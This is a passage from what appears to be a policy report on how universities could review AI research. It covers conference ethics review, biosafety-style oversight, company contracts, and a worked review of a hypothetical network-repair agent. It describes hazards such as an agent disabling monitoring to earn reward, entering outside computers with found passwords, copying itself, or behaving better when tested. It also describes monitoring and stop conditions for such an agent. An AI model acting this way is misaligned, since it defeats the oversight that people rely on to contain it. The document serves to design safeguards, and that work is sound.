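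The same self-selection limits any voluntary service. Researchers ask for help only if they suspect a problem and are willing to hear advice that could delay the project. A team that sees its network agent purely as a repair tool has no reason to ask about misuse. Even if it notices the danger, it may choose not to ask because it would have to ignore the advice.

Researchers can miss a lot even when they are required to look for risks, as an experiment by a British research funder showed. Prunkl and colleagues recount that the funder required nanoscientists applying for grants to list possible harm to health, the environment and society. Most listed fairly minor risks, such as those to laboratory safety. Very few mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, these applicants said they lacked guidance and felt out of their depth. Those who considered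 larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

The specialists may have helped the researchers see more, or researchers who already worried about larger effects may have been more likely to invite specialists. The same problem would make it hard to show that a consultation service helps. Its clients' projects might turn out better than average simply because careful researchers use it.

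A university could reduce self-selection by letting someone else start the consultation, such as a grants office that notices a planned release of model weights. Stanford's ESR goes further by making review compulsory for applicants.

### NeurIPS from 2020 onwards

Conference reviewers can examine the ethics of a paper without researchers asking for advice, although researchers choose where to submit. When NeurIPS introduced broader-impact statements in 2020, only researchers with very theoretical papers could write that the question did not apply. Reviewers were to check whether authors had addressed the subject adequately and could flag ethical concerns, but the conference would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

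Flagged papers went to ethics advisers only if their technical reviews were strong, which helps explain why the advisers saw only 13 papers that year. The filter saved the advisers' time, since the conference would probably have rejected technically weak papers anyway. But a weak paper can still describe a dangerous tool, and its authors can put it online. The count of 13 therefore does not measure how many submissions raised serious concerns.

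Evidence on the quality of the first statements is anecdotal. Prunkl and colleagues report that several reviewers complained about them on social media. They also point to the US National Science Foundation, where critics have long found that applicants' statements on broader impacts lack substance. Computer scientists are rarely trained to predict their work's effects on society and have little incentive to draw attention to the worst ones. A shallow statement can itself do harm if readers take it as a sign that somebody has examined the risks.

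The checklist that NeurIPS added in 2021, and still used in 2026, has more specific questions, but it hardly changed how often papers that used data workers mentioned an ethics review. The conference also has a code of ethics, and the 2023 version, which Cranor and colleagues quote, requires researchers who study people to follow their institution's review procedure. If the institution has none, they can arrange an informal equivalent, such as a review by peers. This could bring some review to researchers at institutions without committees, but the peers might be friends from the same laboratory.

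### The 2024 proposals for conferences

Cranor and colleagues wrote their proposals for the Computing Research Association. Three of the four worked at universities or colleges and one at Meta. They preferred a separate ethics committee with members from several disciplines, as NeurIPS had tried. Ordinary reviewers would flag papers for this committee, and the conference could accept a flagged paper on condition that it passed the committee's review. They also considered leaving ethics to ordinary reviewers or to the senior academics who oversee them, but the reviewers may lack the expertise and the senior academics may lack the time.

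Reviewing only flagged papers puts the ethics committee's expertise where it is most useful, but the committee never sees a paper that no reviewer flags. Cranor and colleagues warn that a reviewer could raise an objection to delay a competitor's work. They recommend that conferences publish the number of ethics reviews and their general outcomes, and that professional organisations refuse to sponsor conferences that do not. Outsiders could then see whether an ethics committee ever changes or stops anything.

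Computer security conferences have adopted some of the strictest rules. USENIX Security required every paper submitted to its 2025 meeting to include a section on ethics. It warned that it might reject papers, whatever their scientific value, if their authors had failed to address possible harm. Approval from a research ethics committee would not be enough, because the conference did not expect such committees to understand security research well. Under this rule, the Minnesota researchers would have had to explain the burden their flawed patches placed on the Linux maintainers, even with their letter of exemption.

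Conferences can also require authors to disclose financial ties to companies. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy told authors to disclose relevant financial interests in the final version of their papers. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, asked authors in 2023 to leave funding details out of their submissions so that reviewers could not identify them. Readers of the published papers can see who paid, but the reviewers may have judged a study of a company's product without knowing that the company funded it. Cranor and colleagues suggest that someone other than the ordinary reviewers could check for conflicts of interest.

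### What a late review can still change

Review at publication works best when publication itself would cause the harm. A paper that reveals a flaw in widely used software can help criminals attack it. In its 2025 rules, the IEEE symposium therefore expected researchers to tell the software's makers in nearly every case, normally 45 to 90 days before publication, to give them time to repair the flaw. Reviewers can also ask authors to remove a dataset, explain a danger or withhold code.

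Conference reviewers cannot undo what happened during the research. In a 2015 study of internet censorship, researchers used the browsers of thousands of people around the world to test access to websites, without their knowledge or consent. The programme committee of SIGCOMM, a networking conference, debated the paper at length and published it with a statement about its ethical problems. Prunkl and colleagues think the case shows how hard it is for a conference to enforce standards that its field has not yet agreed on.

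Another difficulty is that researchers often post papers online before a conference has reviewed them. Cranor and colleagues acknowledge this problem but offer no solution. Rejection after a paper is posted may hurt the researcher's career without removing the paper from circulation.

Conference rules can even encourage a risky release. Under the 2023 NeurIPS code, authors should provide enough information to reproduce their results, and model weights are one example of what they can provide. The group in the agent project might publish its weights partly to satisfy reviewers. Cranor and colleagues suggest a safer option, which is for authors to explain why a release would be unwise or let reviewers examine the material in a controlled setting. The controlled setting would let reviewers check the agent without making it public.

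A late review may still influence the next project. If doctoral students know that a leading conference will ask how they limited harm, they have a reason to think about harm before they collect data. That could be the most valuable effect of conference rules, but it would be hard to measure because studies that researchers decide not to run don't produce papers.

### Comparing the arrangements

| | Embedded ethicist | Consultation service | Conference reviewers |
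|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | From planning onwards, if the team involves the ethicist early | Whenever researchers ask | After the research, and often after a paper is online |
| Coverage | Teams with the money and willingness to include an ethicist | Researchers who suspect a problem and want advice | All submissions in principle; a full ethics review only for flagged papers |
| Independence | Weak if the team or sponsor pays; better with separate funding | Outside the team, but often inside the same university | Outside the university, though reviewers may not know who funded the work |
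| Power | Persuasion | Advice | Required changes or rejection of the paper |

An embedded ethicist has the best chance of improving a design, because the engineers can still change it easily. Conference reviewers have more independence and power, but less of the work can be changed by the time they see it. A consultation service can advise a team without an ethicist, provided somebody recognises the need for it.

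Conferences could make the earlier advice harder to ignore. McLennan and colleagues want embedded ethicists to report the main issues they identified, the reasons for the team's decisions and any remaining disagreements, within the limits of confidentiality. If a conference asked for such a report with the paper, reviewers could see whether the team had dismissed a serious warning. A lead developer who expected reviewers to check this would have a stronger reason to listen to warnings during the project.

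## How can a university review alignment and dangerous capabilities?

Stanford's ESR covers a wider range of harms than an ordinary ethics committee, but it has no category for a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Bernstein and colleagues sorted the issues from its first year into 14 themes, including dual use and errors by the tool. Neither of those two themes covers an agent that learns to silence an alarm because its reward favours silence. Nobody is misusing that agent, and it is doing what its training encouraged. The common risks that Stanford HAI listed in 2024 also leave out unintended goals.

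The ESR's panelists noticed a fault of this kind in the AI tutoring project, so reviewers can find one without a category for it. But researchers tend to look for the risks that a form mentions. Even research on AI safety may never reach a committee. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which presents a safety training method for reasoning models, lists committee approval as not applicable. So do *SREGym* and *AgentFugue* (2026), the latter of which is about using more agents on long tasks.

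No university appears to have a board devoted to alignment, although one could exist without being publicized. The closest bodies may be the Committees for Ethics in Security-Relevant Research at some German institutions. The Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, and the German Research Foundation (DFG) set up a joint committee that promotes and guides them, according to the Leopoldina's *Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research*. DFG's *Security-relevant research in times of geopolitical polarisation* (2024) lists both generative AI and pathogens as subjects of dual-use research. A German committee could therefore ask whether criminals might use the hypothetical network agent, but it might not ask what the agent would do by itself, because these committees deal with misuse by people.

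A university that wants to review alignment would have to assemble a procedure from tools that other people designed for other purposes.

### A risk questionnaire for AI papers

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes one such tool, a sheet of 15 questions for researchers to answer about their own papers. An "x-risk", or existential risk, is one that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Seven questions need written answers and eight are boxes to tick. The table adds answers that the team in the hypothetical agent project might give.

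| Question | What researchers consider | Possible answer for the agent project |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overview | How the work should reduce existential risk | Quick repairs could make networks more resilient |
| 2. Direct effects | Which hazards, weaknesses or failures it addresses directly | Few, because the agent is not a safety method |
| 3. Diffuse effects | Which wider factors it improves, such as monitoring or safety culture | Better maintenance |
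| 4. What's at stake | A future case in which this research could prevent a sudden, large loss of life, or at least do great good | Restoring a hospital network after an attack |
| 5. Result fragility | Whether the results rest on strong assumptions, lack tests on leading models or tasks, or depend on delicate settings | Perhaps, because every network is fictitious |
| 6. Problem difficulty | Whether it is implausible that a machine could ever do the task much better than people | No |
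| 7. Human unreliability | Whether the approach depends on expert supervision or human reliability | Yes, if a person must approve risky commands |
| 8. Competitive pressures | Whether the approach costs performance or money | Yes, if approval slows repairs |
| 9. Overview of the balance | How the work improves safety more than general capabilities | Hard to argue |
| 10. Red teaming | How the work could speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer | Repair skills could help with attacks |
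| 11. General tasks | Whether it advances a usual task of capabilities research | Yes |
| 12. General goals | Whether it helps with broad abilities such as planning or reasoning | Yes, planning |
| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | Whether people's skill at the task closely follows their cognitive ability or education | Possibly |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | Whether any gain in safety comes from advancing other capabilities | Yes |
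| 15. Other | Remaining clarifications and doubts | Whether attackers or defenders would benefit more |

Question 6 is included because a future AI might supersede present work on a problem that machines can solve better than people. Question 8 is meant to identify methods that companies would probably abandon under competition unless regulation required them. Questions 11 to 14 are meant to detect "capabilities externalities", gains in general ability that accompany the intended gain in safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer settles whether a project reduces existential risk.

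At least two papers include a completed sheet. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) acknowledges in its sheet that making AI better at forecasting could improve its general capabilities. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on language models and their defences, acknowledges in its own that automated attack tools could make AI more reliable and so strengthen the economic incentive to let it act autonomously. Hendrycks and Mazeika helped write both papers, so these examples show that the sheet is usable but not that it has spread much beyond its designers.

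In both papers, the researchers answered the question about drawbacks with a specific admission that a critic could dispute. But they were judging their own finished work, and they concluded that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The sheet would need changes before a university could use it to approve projects. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed it for safety papers, so most of the first half is about how the work helps. None of the 15 questions covers what the system can reach during training, who can copy its weights or when the team would stop.

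### How biosafety committees sort projects

Biosafety committees offer a better model for deciding whether work may begin. At Stanford University, a laboratory needs approval from the biosafety committee before it starts working with infectious agents or certain kinds of engineered genetic material, and must keep that approval for as long as the work lasts.

Biosafety committees sort projects by the danger of the material and the containment it requires. Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2026) lists one project under the relevant section of the National Institutes of Health guidelines, a risk group and a biosafety level. The project was in risk group 1 and biosafety level 1, the lowest of each. The committee approved it on condition that the lead researcher correct the form, for example by adding two viruses to the description.

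Some changes to an approved project require the committee to review it again. UMass Dartmouth lists new hazardous agents, a higher risk group, substantial changes to the research design that affect safety, and a move to a new facility that requires reassessing containment. Close equivalents in AI projects include giving an agent new tools, switching to a stronger base model, or moving the training to computers with an internet connection.

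A biologist usually knows which organism an experiment will use before it begins, but an AI team may discover what its model can do only after training it. A university would therefore have to treat its first classification of a model as provisional and retest the model periodically.

### The new US rules on dangerous biology

American rules on dual-use biology changed in 2025 and 2026. In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 directed the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 dual-use research policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might make a biological agent more dangerous.

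The replacement, the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on 20 July 2026. It moves from a list-based to a risk-based approach. Research is "dangerous gain-of-function" if it could have serious negative consequences for society and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible.

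| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Research that could potentially have one of the seven outcomes and serious consequences | Allowed only after review by an independent national body, to make sure it is not dangerous gain-of-function research |
| Research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
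| Other research that could pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's ability to oversee the work |

Before applying for federal money, lead researchers must state in writing whether their project falls into either gain-of-function category. If it may, they write an initial analysis of risks and benefits with a local review body, which has at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If the funding agency is considering the project, they add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The national body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. The local body checks each funded project at least once a year.

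If a project unexpectedly looks like dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead researcher must stop it immediately and notify the funder and the institution's responsible officers within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that fail to recognise and report such work can lose their eligibility for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

In Zurich and China, a team that sees no risk in its own project may never apply for review. AI reviewers could address this problem with audits like those in the new American policy. The national body may audit up to 25% of researchers' negative statements each year, which gives researchers a reason to answer carefully. The policy also makes privately funded work harder to hide. An institution with federal life sciences funding must look for potentially dangerous research supported by other sponsors and report it every year, although the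 ban covers only federal money.

There is no evidence yet of how well this works. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their local review bodies.

### Do the biology rules reach AI?

The policy applies to AI-designed organisms once a proposal includes plans to make them. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even when researchers develop models or use them to design new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The White House will convene officials from several agencies to monitor AI in biology, but this does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out.

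A second policy followed on 5 November 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers check the customers and the sequences they order. These duties apply to suppliers and customers, but not necessarily to developers of AI design tools.

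This places few demands on AI developers but adds a check at the point where a design becomes a physical object. An AI-generated DNA sequence can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. A network agent has no comparable stage because the software is ready to use when someone downloads it, so the last good opportunity for review is before the group releases the weights.

### Company frameworks and safety cases

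AI companies have written or proposed rules for dangerous capabilities. According to the Congressional Research Service, OpenAI published a framework in May 2026 that covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In June, Anthropic proposed a framework for governments under which developers would test their most advanced models, reduce catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. The proposal's risk categories include offensive cyber operations and loss of control.

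A university can adopt these categories as a list of capabilities to test. Like companies, it can also make conditional commitments, deciding before training which test results would require stronger safeguards. Copying a company's thresholds would be less sensible, because a company can keep a dangerous model on its own servers, monitor its use and withdraw it, options that a laboratory gives up when it publishes weights. Companies also have a commercial interest in where they set their thresholds.

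Tests should examine both the model and the setting where researchers plan to use it. *Model Evaluations for Extreme Risks* argues that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in fields that seem low-risk. Repairing fictitious office networks could easily seem low-risk.

A safety case can bring the results together in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. The agent team might claim that its agent cannot affect any computer outside the laboratory. It would divide this into smaller claims and provide a test for each. Two of these might be that the training computers have no route to the internet and that staff can shut them down within a minute. Reviewers would then look for the weakest claim.

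The main advantage is that the team has to show why the project is safe, instead of waiting for the panel to discover a danger. But a persuasive argument can rest on a poor test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that the risks may still be high even when evaluators search a system for weaknesses and find none. The result depends on who searches, how many attempts they make, and what access and tools they have.

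### What the Singapore Consensus asks of researchers

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a research agenda published in July 2026, with Casper and Mindermann among its lead writers. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including people from companies, government institutes and universities. It identifies what researchers should study and imposes no duties on universities, but several of its priorities are useful to reviewers.

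One priority is testing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, for the worst misuse before release. This includes deliberately retraining them to cause harm, because people who download the weights can remove many safeguards. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove. Another priority is finding tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may therefore hide its abilities or behave better than usual.

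A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. In plain terms:

1. Give an agent only the permissions it needs.
2. Make each agent identifiable, so that people can trace its actions.
3. Keep records that others can audit.
4. Check an agent before deploying it.
5. Make it resist deliberate attacks.
6. Keep groups of agents stable.
7. Check that it stays safe while running.
8. Make sure people can interrupt it.
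9. Make its behaviour understandable.
10. Keep people in charge of oversight.

Some of these measures are much easier to carry out than others. Casper and Mindermann say researchers are still studying how to make multiple agents work together safely, whereas a laboratory can already restrict permissions. They also think existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, a university can reduce some risks without waiting for researchers to solve alignment.

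### A worked review of the agent project

The following review is an illustration. No university is known to use it, and the scores and conditions are invented.

The team applies for review before training begins. The panel includes someone who has trained AI agents, a network security specialist and an ethicist, none of whom has ties to the sponsor. The team supplies its reward function, a diagram of everything the agent can reach and a list of the people who will have access to the weights.

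The panel starts with possible hazards. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a formula for thinking about them:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability ÷ Ability to cope

The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact, so the formula doesn't give a precise number. For the agent, the hazard might be its tendency to silence alarms. Exposure depends on how many real machines it can reach, and vulnerability on how easily it could damage them. Backups and a stop switch improve the university's ability to cope, but that ability is close to zero once the weights are public.

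The panel then scores each hazard from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses this method for an agent that researches questions on the web. It gives poor alignment an impact of only 2, because a person reads and verifies the agent's output. The network agent runs commands that nobody checks first, so the panel gives poor alignment a higher impact score.

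| Hazard | Impact | Likelihood | Condition for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent turns off monitoring to earn its reward | 4 | 4 | Base the reward on a separate record that the agent cannot alter |
| The agent uses a password it finds to enter an outside computer | 5 | 2 | Remove all real passwords and outside connections |
| Somebody copies the weights before the panel has decided on release | 4 | 2 | Limit access to named people and record every copy |
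| A stranger retrains the released model for attacks | 5 | 3 | Test for this before release |

These scores are judgements, and another panel might choose different ones. Their main use is to expose disagreements. If the professor gives the password hazard a likelihood of 1 and the security specialist gives it a 4, the panel knows where to ask for evidence.

#### Containment

The panel should inspect containment directly rather than rely on a diagram, because even companies with specialist staff can make mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, according to the evaluation organisation METR, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

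Someone outside the team therefore checks that the training computers cannot reach the internet or the rest of the university. The agent gets permission to change only the fictitious networks. The panel asks for barriers that would hold even if the agent tried to get past them, because good behaviour in most runs is not enough.

Nines of reliability measure how often a safeguard works. If a safeguard works with probability *p*, its number of nines is *k* = −log<sub>10</sub>(1 − *p*). A safeguard that works in 99.9% of runs has three nines, but it would still fail about 100 times over 100,000 training runs. The team would need about 3,000 independent test runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Even then, the result would hold only if the agent behaved the same way outside the tests.

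#### Access to weights and monitoring

During the project, only named members of the team may copy the weights. The sponsor's staff follow the same rule. Because the sponsor also provides computing credits, the panel asks whether any training will take place on the sponsor's machines and who there could copy the model.

The team records every command the agent runs and keeps the record where the agent cannot reach it. Software alerts staff to suspicious commands, and a person reads a random sample each week in case the software misses something. The team also compares the agent's behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour in ordinary training. A large difference would suggest that the test results are unreliable. If the team runs several copies at once, it checks whether they exchange messages that the task does not require.

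#### Conditions for stopping

Before training starts, the team agrees to stop at once if:

- the agent contacts a computer outside the permitted network;
- it alters or disables the records;
- it tries to copy itself or obtain permissions it was not given;
- the monitoring fails and staff cannot restore it immediately.

The team must tell the panel within 24 hours, a deadline borrowed from the biology policy, and may resume only with the panel's consent. It must also return to the panel before adding new tools, changing the base model or connecting the agent to a real network. The university's computing service can shut down the training without asking the lead professor, who works for the sponsor one day a week and might hesitate.

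#### The release decision

After training, security specialists compare the agent with the base model the team started from. They measure how well each can attack test networks before and after trying to retrain it for harm. The comparison matters because a dangerous ability is a weaker reason to withhold the new model if anyone can already download a model that has it.

If the agent is no better at attacks than the base model, the panel allows the release. If it is much better, the group publishes the paper but withholds the weights. If the result is unclear, outside researchers can use the agent on the university's computers under supervision, and the university can widen this access later.

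The group may also have to warn others about a dangerous capability. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a central coordinator that would collect evidence of such capabilities and help developers share it early with government agencies and other companies. Until that coordinator exists, the panel should agree in advance whom to contact.

American export controls would probably not settle the matter. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that they do not cover technology from fundamental research when researchers intend to publish it. But researchers can lose this exemption if they accept restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons, and may then need a licence to share the technology with foreign nationals. The group should therefore take legal advice before promising its sponsor to keep the weights secret.

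### Are academic models too weak to matter?

One objection to university review is that universities have much less computing power than the leading companies and cannot build the most dangerous models. A panel might spend months examining a modest agent while companies release far stronger ones.

This objection is weak because a laboratory need not train its models from nothing. The agent team can download an open-weight model, on which a company has already spent a great deal of computing power, and train it further for a specific task. Casper and Mindermann estimate from common benchmarks that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. They also report that new AI models have raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. If the estimate holds, a university could have similar abilities on its own computers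 within about a year. Benchmarks may exaggerate how close the open models are, since a model can do well on a test and still struggle with practical work.

This also makes the university's computing budget a poor measure of how dangerous its research could be. A rule that sent only large training runs to review would miss a short run that made a powerful downloaded model capable of carrying out attacks. The company's credits would also let the agent project use more computing than the university's budget allows.

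An agent can also do damage without being especially capable. If the laboratory leaves a real administrator's password where an agent can find it, even a mediocre agent could delete somebody's files.

Plenty of academic work doesn't need an alignment review, such as training a small model that classifies photographs of leaves and has no access to tools or outside computers. A university could exempt these projects and concentrate its reviews on those that train agents, test dangerous abilities or release powerful models.

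### Would review slow safety research?

Safety researchers may have a different objection, that reviewers without much AI expertise might refuse their work because it sounds alarming. The researchers sometimes have to create dangerous behaviour to study it, for example by training a model to deceive its users or building tools that defeat safeguards. Even a short delay for review could matter if companies are releasing new models in the meantime.

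No established university alignment reviews exist, so nobody can say how long one would take. Of the closest comparisons, Stanford's ESR gives feedback within one to two weeks, while the national body for high-risk biology may take 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. A 90-day review would be a serious obstacle for a doctoral student with a conference deadline.

A university can limit the delay by sorting projects by risk, as biosafety committees do. One expert could take a few days to approve a study of an existing model on an isolated computer, and the full panel would meet only for the riskiest work. The panel could also approve a series of similar experiments together, as long as the team stayed within the agreed limits.

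The categories should change with experience. UC Irvine's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC)* describes NIH's year-long process to modernise biosafety oversight. Among other things, NIH wants to know which types of research may need less oversight because researchers have accumulated safety data. An AI panel could likewise drop checks that never find a problem.

A project's safety purpose should not exempt it from review. If researchers train an agent to deceive people for a safety study, it needs at least as much containment as an agent that repairs networks. *HarmBench* acknowledges that tools for testing safeguards could also hasten the use of autonomous AI. For safety projects, the panel could focus on containment and release, and leave the choice of research question to the researchers.

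## How do agreements between AI companies and universities provide for review?

In the worked review of the agent project, the panel decided when training must stop, who could copy the weights and whether the group could release them. The company funding part of the work could dispute any of these decisions if its contract gave it different rights. Even if a sponsored research agreement never mentions ethics or alignment, its terms on publication, confidentiality, ownership and termination affect how much a reviewer can see and change.

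### Publication and confidentiality

The British government publishes the Lambert Toolkit, a set of model research contracts for universities and companies. In most of its agreements between one university and one company, the university shows the company a planned publication in advance. The company can ask for a delay while it applies for a patent, or object to the release of its own confidential information. Under the toolkit's contract research agreement, however, the company owns the results, and the university needs its permission to publish them.

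Stanford's policy on openness in research is closer to the first type. A sponsor may see a paper before publication, but any delay should normally last no more than 90 days.

A short delay does little harm to most papers, and it can be useful if the paper describes a flaw the company has to repair. The grounds on which a company may object matter more than the length of the delay. If it can object only to the disclosure of a patentable invention or a trade secret, it can't suppress a finding merely for being embarrassing. But a contract can define confidential information so broadly that it includes the results of every test on the company's model.

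AI companies use restrictive wording in some contracts with the firms that evaluate their models. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a contract that can bar a firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. One person familiar with such work told Reuters that companies' crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. A university that tests a sponsor's model could face the same problem.

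Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, has agreed better terms with OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's summary of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. A university could ask a sponsor for the same two terms, which would protect real trade secrets and still let readers know that information had been removed.

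If a confidentiality clause lets only the project team see the company's information, the university's own alignment panel cannot examine the reward function or the records of earlier failures. The contract should list the panel among the permitted readers. If the agent damages an outside computer, the contract should also let the team warn the computer's owner without first asking the sponsor.

Study participants may have to sign confidentiality agreements too. McKee warns that a participant who does not understand a commercial contract may be afraid to report a real danger, even if the contract allows it. The participant may worry about being sued or losing the payment. An ethics committee could ask the company to state in plain language, at the top of the form, that participants may report dangers.

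### Ownership, access and the right to stop

Several other clauses could defeat a review of the agent project. The last column below contains suggestions, not terms from an existing contract.

| Clause | What it could let the company do | A safer term |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Release the agent after the university has decided to withhold it | Neither side releases the weights until the panel has decided |
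| Data and model access | Provide only a filtered version of its own model, or change the model halfway through | One fixed version stays available, with and without safety filters, until testing ends |
| Choice of projects | Pay for the repair agent but refuse a study of how it could attack networks | The university controls part of the budget and can spend it on safety tests |
| Termination | Stop paying when a safety pause makes the project late | A pause ordered by the panel is not a breach of contract |
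| Disclosure of funding | Keep its role out of the paper | Every paper names the company, its computing credits and the lead professor's job there |

Ownership is especially important when the result is a model. Under some Lambert agreements the university owns the results and licenses them to the company, while under others the company owns them and the university may use them for teaching and research. A university that owns the weights should still check the licence, which may allow the company to sell the agent while the panel is still testing it.

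The terms on model access determine how much a test can show. When the nonprofit METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. A university with access only to the public version would have trouble telling whether the model itself behaved safely or a filter was catching its mistakes.

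Termination terms are easy to overlook because both sides expect the project to succeed. Suppose an AI agent in training contacts an outside computer, and the university's computing service shuts down the training. If the contract promises a finished agent by June, the university may have broken it by stopping the training, even though doing so was the safe choice. A lead professor who knows this has a reason to call the incident minor.

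### Who selects the projects, and who reviews them?

Large partnerships often cover dozens of projects, so the people who choose between proposals have a good opportunity to ask about harm. The four arrangements below give this task to different people.

| Partnership | What it provides | Who selects projects | Ethics or alignment review described at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, 2017 | $240 million from IBM over ten years | MIT and IBM together, from proposals by their researchers | None |
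| NextGenAI, 2025 | $50 million in grants, computing funds and model access from OpenAI for 15 institutions | Not explained | None |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | More than £15 million at first, from governments, charities and companies | The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with expert advisers | None beyond the assessment of proposals |
| AI Safety Fund, 2023 | More than $10 million at first, from four AI companies and charitable donors | The fund's administrator, with an advisory committee | None beyond the assessment of proposals |

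The MIT-IBM laboratory is the closest form of partnership, because people from both institutions work on the same projects. Its founding announcement listed the social benefits of AI among its research themes, but that doesn't mean anyone examines the laboratory's other projects for harm. MIT's ethics committee still has to approve research on people, but no separate ethics or alignment review for the laboratory's projects appears to be public.

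The projects in OpenAI's NextGenAI consortium differ widely in how much review they need. Oxford's Bodleian Library uses OpenAI's technology to transcribe rare texts, which has little need for alignment review. Researchers at MIT can use the funding to train and adapt their own models, and some of that work might need it. OpenAI's launch announcement does not separate projects by risk or name anyone to review them. The members' ordinary review committees are therefore the only documented check, and they will see only the projects that involve people.

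Pooled funds give any single company less influence over which projects are chosen. The UK AI Security Institute runs one such fund, the Alignment Project, whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI joined in 2026 and said its money would not affect which projects were selected. A researcher whose work annoys one of these companies would still have other backers, although the companies may share an interest in avoiding some subjects.

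The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, first administered the fund, with advice from independent experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers. The forum took over management in 2025 after Meridian closed. This removed an intermediary between the companies and the researchers they pay, so the advisers' independence matters more.

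Both funds employ or consult people who understand AI safety, so their selectors are better prepared than most ethics committees to notice a dangerous experiment. But selectors mainly judge whether a proposal is promising, so a brilliant plan to build an agent that evades monitoring could win a grant without anyone checking the computers the agent will run on. The funds could fix this with little effort by asking finalists for a containment plan.

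### The AI Scientist at the University of British Columbia

A project by the University of British Columbia (UBC) and the Japanese company Sakana AI shows how a university can review joint work with a company. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that proposes research ideas, writes and runs code to test them, and writes a paper on the results. Researchers from the University of Oxford and Canada's Vector Institute were also on the team.

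To see whether the papers could pass peer review, the team submitted three of them to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. People chose the most promising outputs but did not edit them. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The other two scored below the threshold. The team's researchers judged none of the three good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions, compared with 70% at the workshop.

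#### What the university checked

The experiment's subjects were the workshop's reviewers. UBC's Behavioural Research Ethics Board approved the experiment, and the team got permission from the conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers. The reviewers knew that a few of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones, and they could decline to review any paper that might be AI-generated. The team had decided in advance to withdraw all three AI-generated papers after the review, whatever their scores.

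These conditions compare well with those of the Zurich experiment on Reddit, whose researchers argued that asking for consent would have made their study unfeasible. At the workshop, reviewers knew about the experiment and the test was still blind. The warning may have made them more suspicious than usual, so their scores are an imperfect measure of how they would treat an AI-generated paper without warning, but that seems an acceptable drawback for letting them choose.

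Withdrawal also protected the workshop's other authors, who were not part of the study. They had not chosen to compete with a machine, and an accepted AI paper might have taken one of their places. The team's stated reason for withdrawal, however, was that it did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed on standards for disclosing and evaluating it.

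UBC also reviewed the researchers' financial and professional ties and approved them under its conflict of interest policies. Several co-authors were Sakana AI employees or consultants, and some authors list both the company and the university as affiliations. The principal investigator, Jeff Clune, was affiliated with Google DeepMind and the Vector Institute. The paper states that the project had no connection to Google DeepMind and that Sakana AI did not pay Clune.

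The published disclosures are fairly complete, so readers can judge who might gain from a favourable result. They list who prepared the ethics application and the outside funders: Schmidt Futures, a Canadian research council, the Vector Institute, a Canadian programme for AI professors and a private donor. The university may have imposed conditions on the researchers after its conflict review, but the paper mentions only the approval.

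#### What these checks left open

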